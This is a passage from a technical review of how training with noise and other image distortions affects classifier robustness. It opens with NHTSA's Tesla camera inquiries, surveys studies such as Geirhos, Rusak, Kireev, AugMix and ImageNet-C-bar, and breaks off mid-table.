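Records from systems in use should be the most direct evidence, and cars provide the most of them. In October 2024 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). The cars have a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving", though a person must supervise it.

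By July 2026, NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one fatal and one with an injury. These figures come from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting. In each crash, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. NHTSA had moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. The inquiry was still open in late July.

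One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing the forward radar from its cars in 2021 and has since relied on cameras. NHTSA thinks the document may show that the company knew of weaknesses in this approach. The agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 decision to change the warning for degraded performance from red to yellow and remove its sound. That change matters for any camera-based system that relies on a person to take over when the picture gets worse.

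Other Tesla inquiries deal with different problems. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking, covering 695,000 cars, because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Another inquiry, from 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights.

No public record of these crashes separates the effect of sensor noise from that of glare, fog, dust or darkness. Glare, fog and dust, the three conditions that NHTSA lists, are not forms of noise. Glare saturates pixels and scatters light inside the lens, while fog and dust reduce contrast and hide distant objects. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance that the cars drove in such conditions. A human driver might have crashed in some of these cases too.

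More crash reports would not necessarily show whether image noise contributes to crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings on crashes in which the driver-assistance system was reportedly active, but redactions limit what the public can learn about the causes. To isolate the effect of noise, an investigator would need the unprocessed camera frames from the seconds before a crash, along with the exposure time and gain. The investigator could then run the same software on those frames and on versions with less or more noise to see whether noise changed the car's decision.

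## Experiments in training with added noise

Two studies from the University of Tübingen disagree about how far the benefit of training on noisy images extends to other kinds of distortion. In the first, from 2018, networks trained on one kind of noise still performed very poorly on another. In the second, from 2020, training with plain Gaussian noise improved accuracy even on blurred and compressed images.

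### Training on one distortion at a time

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues first compared three standard networks with people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a patterned mask that interrupts further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 classes. Across 82,880 trials with 12 kinds of distortion, people did better than the networks on nearly every kind. When the noise was strong, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture as a bottle.

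Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on distorted images, starting from random weights. A network trained on one distortion beat people at that distortion by a wide margin, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. The two kinds of noise they used were uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, a form of impulse noise. A network trained on either performed close to chance on the other.

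Training on a wider range of distortions did not help with unfamiliar noise. Two further networks were trained on every distortion in the experiment except one of the two kinds of noise. They correctly classified only 11 to 14 per cent of pictures with the missing kind, compared with over 70 per cent for a network trained on it and about 6 per cent for guessing. This is surprising, since the shape of the distribution of independent noise hardly affects a linear score. The networks had evidently learned something specific to the shape of the noise they were trained on.

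### Fine-tuning with Gaussian noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, used a different procedure:

1. Start with a ResNet-50 that has already learned from clean ImageNet photographs.
2. Divide each batch, the group of pictures used for one adjustment of the weights, into two halves.
3. Leave one half clean. To the other half, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and clip the results, as in ImageNet-C.
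4. Adjust the weights to reduce the ordinary classification error on both halves, in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it knows.
5. When progress stops, make the steps ten times smaller and continue.

The training took 30 to 90 passes through the training set. Rusak and colleagues repeated it with different noise strengths (σ) and got the best overall result at about 0.5, stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). They also trained a network on a random mixture of the five noise strengths in ImageNet-C.

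| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, all 15 corruptions | ImageNet-C, without the 3 kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Half with noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Half with noise, five strengths | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |

The last column, which excludes Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, is the fairer test of whether the benefit carries over. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in the full test, so training on it prepares a network for part of that test. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that excluding Gaussian noise alone would not be enough, because training with it also changes the results for other noise. In the network trained with σ = 0.5, accuracy rose from 27 to 59 per cent on shot noise and from 24 to 57 per cent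 on impulse noise. The three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the full test but account for about three-fifths of the 10.2-point gain.

The average gain on the other 12 corruptions was 4.8 points. Accuracy rose by 11 points for frosted glass, 10 for pixelation and 9 for JPEG compression. It did not change for reduced contrast and fell by 2 points for fog, compared with the 10-point loss for fog that Yin and colleagues measured when they trained with noise. Even the fairer 4.8-point average slightly overstates the benefit, because Rusak and colleagues chose σ by its results on ImageNet-C.

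Training with the mixture of five strengths gave 67 per cent accuracy on Gaussian noise, compared with 58 per cent for the single strength, but lower accuracy on the non-noise corruptions. The best training noise therefore depends on whether a developer wants protection against noise or against degradation in general.

### Why the two studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 30 per cent, then added uniform noise at one of eight strengths. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of about 0.52 before clipping. Dividing this by the contrast gives 1.7, more than three times the σ of 0.5 that worked best in the later study. But by the same measure, five of the eight strengths (including zero) were below 0.5, so the networks also trained on plenty of moderate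 noise.

Training with strong noise does not always prevent transfer to other kinds of noise. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, trained the network VGG-19 on clean images and on images mixed with Gaussian noise, in which the object made up only a fifth of the mixture. The network then did much better than an ordinary one on salt-and-pepper noise made by the method of Geirhos and colleagues. VGG-19 had already learned from clean ImageNet images, though, so the experiment does not show how much that earlier training and the clean images used alongside the noisy ones each contributed.

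Kireev and colleagues varied the share of noisy images used to train networks from random weights. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The scores on corrupted images include the three kinds of noise.

| Training pictures with noise | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| All | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
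| Half | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

Adding noise to half the pictures in each batch gave better results on both corrupted sets than adding it to all of them, because the clean pictures keep the network from overfitting to one noise level. On a CIFAR-10 picture, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.77, which varies by only about 0.04 between samples. A network trained only on noisy pictures therefore trains almost entirely at one distance from the originals. Kireev and colleagues, who call this problem σ-overfitting, found that such a network's error was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both cleaner and noisier pictures.

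Kireev and colleagues chose the best σ separately for each row of the table, so the table does not isolate the effect of the clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best σ was 0.05 when every picture had noise and 0.1 when half did. Clean pictures may therefore help mainly by allowing stronger noise. They also cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on nearly every distortion, and both apparently saw ordinary colour photographs about an eighth of the time.

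Starting from a trained network also seems to help. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they applied their method from random weights. The gains in the table show that earlier training is not essential, but half-noisy training from random weights lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 2.8 points, while fine-tuning lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 0.2.

Ford and colleagues trained another network, Inception-v3, from random weights, adding noise of random strength up to σ = 0.4 to every picture. Its ImageNet-C accuracy rose from 38.8 to 42.7 per cent. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same design with σ = 0.4 noise in half of the pictures, and accuracy rose from 41.6 to 49.5 per cent. The second gain was about twice as large, but the two experiments also differed in their starting weights, share of clean pictures and range of noise strengths.

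Clipping may account for some of the transfer to impulse noise. At σ = 0.5, it turns about a third of mid-grey values fully black or white, so a network trained on this noise has also been trained on something like salt-and-pepper noise. The uniform noise used by Geirhos and colleagues caused no clipping at six of its eight strengths.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Training with noise can make a model more robust to other corruptions, but whether it does depends on the procedure. No experiment described here changed one part of the procedure at a time, so the best-supported approach is the full combination of a trained network, clean pictures in every batch and a tuned noise level.

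### Transfer to correlated noise and bad weather

Jang and colleagues also tested spatially correlated noise, made by randomly shifting the waves that make up natural images. It looks like soft clouds instead of grain. Training on grainy noise did not help with cloudy noise, or vice versa, though one network could learn to handle both. This matters for cameras because demosaicking and smoothing turn independent sensor noise into blotches. Those blotches are much smaller than the clouds in this experiment, so the result suggests that training on independent noise may also fail to help with phone pictures, but it doesn't test this directly.

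People and untrained networks also differed in which noise they found harder. Jang and colleagues measured the share of signal needed for 50 per cent accuracy:

| | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks trained on clean pictures | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed less signal in independent noise than in the other kind, presumably because they average the noise out over an area, while the networks needed more. After training on both kinds of noise, VGG-19 needed less signal in independent noise, as people do, and outperformed all 20 people in both conditions.

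To find where noise training changed the network, Jang and colleagues compared each layer's response to a clean picture with its response to a noisy copy. The effect of the noise grew from layer to layer in the ordinary network, but the effect of independent noise shrank in the noise-trained one. The improvement appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the first layer hardly changed. Noise training apparently teaches a network to combine information over larger areas, not just to smooth the input.

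There is also some evidence from real photographs that training with noise helps models recognise vehicles in bad weather. Jang and colleagues collected 102 pictures of vehicles in rain, snow or fog and 102 in clear conditions. A version of VGG-19 trained on both kinds of noise with all 1,000 ImageNet classes recognised more of the bad-weather vehicles than the ordinary version, and the same number of those in clear conditions. The set is small, covers only eight types of vehicle, and does not test camera noise in low light.

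### Adversarial noise training

Gaussian noise is a convenient choice, but another distribution of the same strength might do more harm and so make a better training partner. Rusak and colleagues let a second network, the generator, search for it. The generator turns Gaussian random numbers z into noise g(z), and the two networks pursue opposite aims:

min over f, max over g: E[error(f(clip(x + g(z))), y)]

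Here f is the classifier, x is an image and y is its correct class. Training the generator increases the classifier's average error, and training the classifier reduces it. The generator must produce noise of a fixed total length, since otherwise it could increase the error just by making the noise stronger.

The noise generator is very small, with about 1,000 parameters. It processes each pixel separately, so it can produce, say, many small changes or a few large ones, but not a pattern across the image. It also does not receive the image as input. These two limits keep the noise close to random and far from an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

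Training alternates between the classifier and the noise generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30 per cent receives noise from the current generator, and 20 per cent from saved earlier versions. Without this replay, the classifier could forget one kind of noise while learning the next, and its ImageNet-C accuracy was 2.2 points lower. Rusak and colleagues also replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch three times in each pass through the data, because an old generator can get stuck on a noise distribution that no longer lowers the classifier's accuracy much.

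To measure the effect, they added noise to each test picture and increased its strength until the classifier made an error. The table gives the median length of the noise at that point.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise needed | Learned noise needed | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 76.1% | 39.0 | 15.7 | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 31.8 | 47.1% |
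| Adversarial noise training | 76.0% | 136.7 | 95.4 | 47.7% |

The three lengths for Gaussian noise correspond to typical changes of about 0.10, 0.19 and 0.35 per colour value. Uniform noise gave almost the same lengths as Gaussian noise in every row, which supports the view that training on either is nearly equivalent. But the learned noise fooled the ordinary network at less than half the length. The shape of a distribution can therefore matter a great deal, and testing with Gaussian noise alone can miss a weakness to another kind of independent noise.

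Adversarial noise training nearly doubled the tolerance of Gaussian noise compared with plain Gaussian training, but accuracy on the 12 other corruptions rose by only 0.6 points. It reached 65 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, while plain Gaussian training at the five matching strengths, a much simpler method, reached 67 per cent. The generator is easiest to justify when the type of noise is unknown.

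In a variation, the generator could also correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels within a 3 × 3 square. Accuracy on snow rose to 39 per cent, from 36 with independent learned noise and 33 without noise training. Overall accuracy was slightly lower than with independent learned noise, at 50.4 per cent against 51.1. Noise correlated over this short range is closer to what demosaicking produces, but Rusak and colleagues did not test the network on camera noise.

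### Ordinary adversarial training

By contrast, ordinary adversarial training, which uses the most harmful small change to each picture, lowered accuracy on corrupted images in tests by Rusak and colleagues. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1 per cent on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2 per cent for the network without adversarial training. Excluding the noise categories, the figures were 32.0 and 42.3 per cent.

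Accuracy fell from 46 to 6 per cent in fog and from 39 to 8 per cent with reduced contrast, but rose for pixelation, frosted glass and JPEG compression. Much of the overall loss reflects a weaker classifier, since accuracy on clean pictures was only about 60 per cent and both networks kept roughly half of their clean accuracy on corrupted pictures.

The size of the permitted change matters. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits. With the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, accuracy on corrupted pictures was 73.8 per cent, slightly below the 74.5 per cent of ordinary training. With a limit of one step, it was 82.7 per cent. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports the same pattern, with smaller limits giving better results on all kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

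Training on changes of one step can help against noise many times larger. Kireev and colleagues explain that worst-case training has to keep the error low throughout a small region around each picture, whereas Gaussian training controls only an average at one distance. If worst-case training pushes the decision boundary further away, random noise must also be larger to cross it. Raising the limit on the size of the changes eventually lowers clean accuracy enough to cancel the benefit.

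On ImageNet-100, adversarial training with the best limits on perturbation size raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent. Training with Gaussian noise added to half the images reached 55.2 per cent on the same test, though it had the advantage of training on noise. Developers who are concerned about poor lighting rather than attacks therefore have little reason to choose adversarial training.

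### Consistency penalties

Training on noisy pictures trains a network to give the correct answer despite the noise. Stability training encourages it to give the same answer with and without the noise, using a consistency penalty on the difference between its outputs for a picture and a disturbed copy. Rusak and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff in which stability training improved robustness to a range of distortions.

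Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, developed a version called DiGN. For each picture, the algorithm draws a noise strength σ at random between 0 and a maximum, adds Gaussian noise n of that strength and minimises

L = error(f(x), y) + λ × mean of D(p(x) ‖ p(x + n))

where p(x) lists the probabilities that the network gives to the classes and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The difference D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

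D(p ‖ q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c), summed over the classes c

If a network choosing between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.85 on the noisy one, the divergence D between the two predictions is about 0.01. If the probability on the noisy picture falls to 0.6, D is 0.23. The penalty therefore grows even while the network still answers "cat". Drawing the noise strength σ at random avoids overfitting to one strength. For small noise, the penalty amounts to one on how steeply the network's output changes with its input, like the penalty Bishop derived for ordinary noise training.

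Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis compared DiGN with training that used the same random noise but no penalty. The noise scores exclude Gaussian noise, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Dataset | Pictures | Ordinary training | Random noise, no penalty | DiGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 94.3% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other noise | 60.3% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 75.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
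| CIFAR-100 | Other noise | 30.6% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean | 59.1% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other noise | 24.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy on noisy pictures came from training with noise. The penalty added 1 to 3 points on those pictures and recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on clean ones. But DiGN's first term also trains on clean pictures, while the version without the penalty adds noise to every picture. Mixing in clean pictures might have recovered the same accuracy without any penalty. Training a network without the penalty on batches in which half the pictures were clean would have settled this.

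Training with noise also brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between the two was 29 percentage points for the ordinary network, 5 for the one trained with random noise, and 4 for the one trained with DiGN. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose the settings that gave high scores on the noisy test images, so results on a new kind of noise would probably be somewhat worse.

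### How many noisy pictures are enough

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur at three strengths. They varied the share of noisy training images from 0 to 100 per cent in nine steps and trained the model ten times for each setting.

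Most of the benefit came from adding noise to the first 5 to 10 per cent of training pictures. When a fifth of the pixels were replaced by black or white, a network trained on clean pictures was right about 25 per cent of the time. A network trained with salt-and-pepper noise in 10 to 20 per cent of its pictures was right about 91 per cent of the time, almost as often as on clean pictures. Larger shares added little. The strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) reduced accuracy on clean pictures as more of the training pictures contained it, while noise with σ = 0.1 hardly affected it.

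A tenth of this training set is 4,500 pictures, few enough to photograph with the actual camera. However, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on the type and strength of degradation it had trained on, so they did not examine whether 10 per cent is enough for a camera whose noise changes with the light, or whether the benefit extends to other noise. A network that has to learn many noise strengths may well need more examples.

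### Choosing the noise for a particular camera

The noise level is the hardest setting to copy from these studies, because the best value depends on picture size and purpose. It was 0.5 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet but 0.1 in the half-noisy CIFAR-10 network of Kireev and colleagues. Few cameras produce noise as strong as 0.5. Take the camera from the earlier worked example, with a read noise of 5 electrons, and suppose that it amplifies a dark area until it appears mid-grey. Before the tone curve, the noise then has these standard deviations:

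| Detected photons per pixel | σ at mid-grey |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 5 or 6 | about 0.5 |

Most systems shrink the picture before it reaches the network. If each new pixel averages a 4 × 4 block of original pixels, independent noise of 0.30 falls to 0.075. Training on a range of strengths that covers the camera's darkest and brightest conditions therefore suits developers who care mainly about sensor noise. A single very strong level makes more sense as general protection against blur and compression.

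Keeping half the training pictures clean is a sensible starting point. This share worked in fine-tuning with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, and a smaller noisy share may suffice if the noise is well known. When a trained network is available, fine-tuning it also takes less computation than training a new one. All the networks in these experiments were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others, may need different settings, but they can also benefit, as Zhang and colleagues showed with noisy squares.

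Matching the structure of the noise may matter as much as matching its strength. Even file compression can affect accuracy. Rusak and colleagues note that Ford and colleagues measured lower accuracy on ImageNet-C's stored JPEG files than on the same corruptions added directly in memory. Passing the noise through a simulated camera, as Jaroensri and colleagues did, would make it more realistic. Their results suggest that this is worth the effort for noise removal, but the gain for classifiers is unknown because the training studies here added simple artificial noise to finished pictures. Testing classifiers on labelled photographs from the intended camera, taken at several light levels and kept out of training, would show whether the simpler noise is good enough.

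## Experiments in training with many kinds of distortion

A camera that produces noise in a dark room may also blur the picture, shift its colours and compress the file. Training with Gaussian noise helps with some of these problems, but it does little for reduced contrast and can make performance in fog worse. Several research groups have therefore trained networks on many kinds of distortion, hoping that a network which learns to ignore them will also ignore unfamiliar ones. To keep ImageNet-C a fair test, most groups excluded its 15 corruptions from training and used other edits, such as rotations.

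### AugMix

A long series of edits soon makes a picture unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoid this by editing several copies lightly and blending them with the original. For each training picture, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Make three copies and apply one to three random edits to each. The nine possible edits move the picture's contents or change its colours, but add no noise or blur.
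2. Average the copies, using three random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original, using a random share m for the original.
4. Repeat the procedure to get a second altered picture.

Consider one pixel with a value of 150 out of 255. The first chain rotates the picture, which brings a darker value of 100 to this position. The second shifts the picture sideways, bringing in a value of 200, then reduces the picture to four brightness levels, which lowers 200 to 192. The third inverts all values above 128, so 150 becomes 105. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is

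0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 192 + 0.2 × 105 = 128.6

With m = 0.4, the final value is

0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 128.6 = 137.2

The pixel ends up only 13 steps from its original value, although the first chain alone changed it by 50. In the full picture, the object stays recognisable, with faint displaced copies around it.

The network then classifies the original and both altered pictures, which gives three lists of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

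L = error(p₀, y) + λ × [D(p₀ ‖ M) + D(p₁ ‖ M) + D(p₂ ‖ M)] / 3

where y is the correct answer, M is the average of the three lists, λ sets the weight of the penalty and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in DiGN. The bracketed average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.11. If the last probability rises to 0.85, it falls to 0.007. The correct answer enters only through the original picture, and the altered ones affect training only through the penalty.

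On CIFAR-10-C, applying one random chain of edits to each picture reduced the error from 26.9 to 17.0 per cent. Blending several chains reduced it to 13.1 per cent, and adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety of edits. AugMix also made predictions steadier, lowering the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4. On CIFAR-10-C, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over four networks, fell from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

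### DeepAugment and PRIME

DeepAugment uses neural networks to distort training pictures. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, took two networks that normally return a picture much like their input. One compresses pictures and the other sharpens them. While a picture passes through, the program randomly damages the network, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with odd colours, smears and textures. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues saved one distorted copy of the training set from each network and trained a classifier on both copies and the originals.

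The choice of network seems to matter little. A version with random, untrained networks did about as well on a test with paintings and other renditions, with an error of 57.6 per cent compared with 57.8.

*PRIME* (2021) mixes the results of a few basic random transformations that filter, warp and recolour the picture. Based on its experiments, the paper attributes the gains in robustness to the mixing and to the diversity of the transformations, and argues that AugMix lacks this diversity. It also criticises DeepAugment as hard to analyse and to apply during training, which is fair because DeepAugment stores two extra copies of the training set.

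### Texture bias and stylised training

Stylised training began with the finding that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and tested people and networks on them. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent of a ResNet-50's.

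Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This replaces the original texture but mostly keeps the outlines, so texture no longer helps to predict the class. They confirmed this with a network that can only examine patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 70 per cent of ordinary pictures but only 10 per cent of stylised ones.

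A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It also did better than the ordinary network on almost every distortion in the study, including uniform noise, but worse on blurred pictures. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail to prepare a network for blur. The network's accuracy on clean photographs was 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 for the ordinary network. Training on both stylised pictures and photographs, then fine-tuning on photographs, raised it to 76.7.

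The paper attributes the robustness to greater use of shape. Stylised training increased both in the experiment, but this does not show that one caused the other. Training on random textures may instead teach a network to ignore fine patterns, including noise.

### Patch Gaussian and the value of variety

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to one random square of each picture. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) designed it as a compromise between adding noise everywhere and blanking out a square, and described it in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. The network learns to handle noise inside the square and can still use fine detail outside it. Zhang and colleagues later used the same idea in FastDINOv2.

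On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian reduced a ResNet-50's average corruption error by 12.8 per cent relative to ordinary training, in a version of the test with 12 corruptions and no extra file compression. Without the noise corruptions, the reduction was only 3.1 per cent. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 76.4 to 76.0 per cent, so the title's claim of no lost accuracy did not quite hold for this network, though it did on CIFAR-10. Lopes and colleagues chose the noise settings by testing on Gaussian noise, which is also in the benchmark.

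Results from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues allow a comparison between plain noise and more varied distortions. This table averages their ResNet-50 corruption errors, measured relative to AlexNet, separately for the three kinds of noise and the other 12 corruptions:

| Training | Clean error | Noise | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 82 | 76 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 51 | 73 |
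| Stylised pictures | 25.4% | 67 | 70 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 67 | 65 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 49 | 63 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45 | 56 |

Training with speckle noise, which grows with the brightness of each pixel, protected against noise almost as well as DeepAugment did and takes one line of code. By this test, a developer who worries only about noise gains little from the more elaborate methods, though they were clearly better on the other corruptions.

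### How close training comes to the test

AugMix improves accuracy on noisy and blurred images, even though it adds no noise or blur in training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this is largely because some of its edits resemble the test corruptions. For example, overlapping shifted copies of a picture look like motion blur, and inverting the brightest values scatters unusual pixels across the picture, as impulse noise does. If they are right, leaving the exact test corruptions out of training does not guarantee a fair test.

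To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each distortion t by its average effect on the features of a network that has not trained on distortions:

f(t) = mean over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the list of features in the network's last hidden layer. The minimal sample distance between a training method and a corruption is then

MSD = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean of f(c)‖

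where a runs over a large sample of the method's distortions and c over random examples of the corruption.

Suppose motion blur changes two features by (3, 1) on average. A method's three distortions change them by (0, 4), (−3, 0) and (3, 2). The last is closest to motion blur, so the distance is 1. The average of the three is (0, 2), which is about 3.2 from motion blur.

Mintun and colleagues use the closest distortion instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise was almost absent from the mixture. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues likewise got most of the benefit of training with noise from a small share of noisy pictures.

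Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.83 for shot noise and 0.76 for Gaussian noise, but only about 0.3 for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

A further experiment directly varied the distance between the training distortions and the test corruptions. Compared with training on the full mixture, training on only the 100 AugMix distortions closest to the test corruptions reduced the error by about a point, while training on the most distant ones raised it by about 5 points. These results are better evidence than the correlation was that resemblance to the test improves the score.

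### ImageNet-C-bar

To test models on unfamiliar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 image filters and noise patterns from the internet and generated 100,000 candidate test sets from them, each about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. They kept the ten corruptions that differed most from ImageNet-C and called the result ImageNet-C-bar. They fixed this procedure before testing any of the training methods, so they did not pick corruptions because a particular method failed on them.

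The table gives the error rates of a ResNet-50 on both sets. The last column is the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new set.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
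| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

(AutoAugment is an older method that searches for the combination of edits with the best clean accuracy.)

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C but differ by more than 4 points on the new set of corruptions, which were chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Much of the improvement was specific to ImageNet-C, especially for methods based on noise. But combining DeepAugment and AugMix still reduced the error on the new set by 9.4 points, so broad training gives some general protection.

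The new set might simply be harder for any robust network. To check, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness came mainly from more training data or a different architecture. The error rose by 1.1 and 0.1 points for two of them and fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points for the others. Performance did not drop consistently, which supports the explanation based on resemblance between the training and test distortions. LAION-C later posed a similar challenge to web-trained models.

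Plasma, brown and Perlin noise, three of the new corruptions, matter more for cameras than the average does. Like processed camera noise, they are correlated between neighbouring pixels, though they form larger blotches. The average error on these three was 47.8 per cent with both ordinary training and AugMix. Patch Gaussian raised it to 49.2 per cent and adversarial noise training to 50.6, while DeepAugment lowered it to 46.9, AutoAugment to 45.5, and DeepAugment and AugMix together to 44.6. The results for the two noise-based methods fit what Jang and colleagues found about grainy and cloudy noise.

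The averages depend heavily on a few corruptions. Without blue-noise samples and checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian performed almost the same as ordinary training, and AugMix's advantage shrank to about 3 points. The distance measure is also imperfect, since it placed blue-noise samples far from impulse noise although the two look alike, perhaps because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones.

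### Natural changes in the pictures

Researchers also disagree about whether improving a model's robustness to artificial distortions helps it handle natural variation in images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that such gains carried over little to natural variation. Their natural test sets include ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of ImageNet's test set, along with images of ordinary objects in unusual settings and frames from videos.

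A more accurate network usually does better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues measure what they call effective robustness:

ρ = A_new − β(A_clean)

A_clean and A_new are the network's accuracies on the original and new test sets, and β gives the typical accuracy on the new set for ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy. Suppose ordinary networks with 77 per cent clean accuracy get 65 per cent on the new set. A new method with the same two scores has an effective robustness of zero, even if it beats an older network that scored 76 and 64.

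Across the models with special training, effective robustness on computed corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Much larger training sets helped most consistently, but only modestly, reducing the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points in the best case.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with other pictures. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, called ImageNet-R, and 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. These are the error rates of a ResNet-50:

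| Training | Computed blur | Real blurry photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
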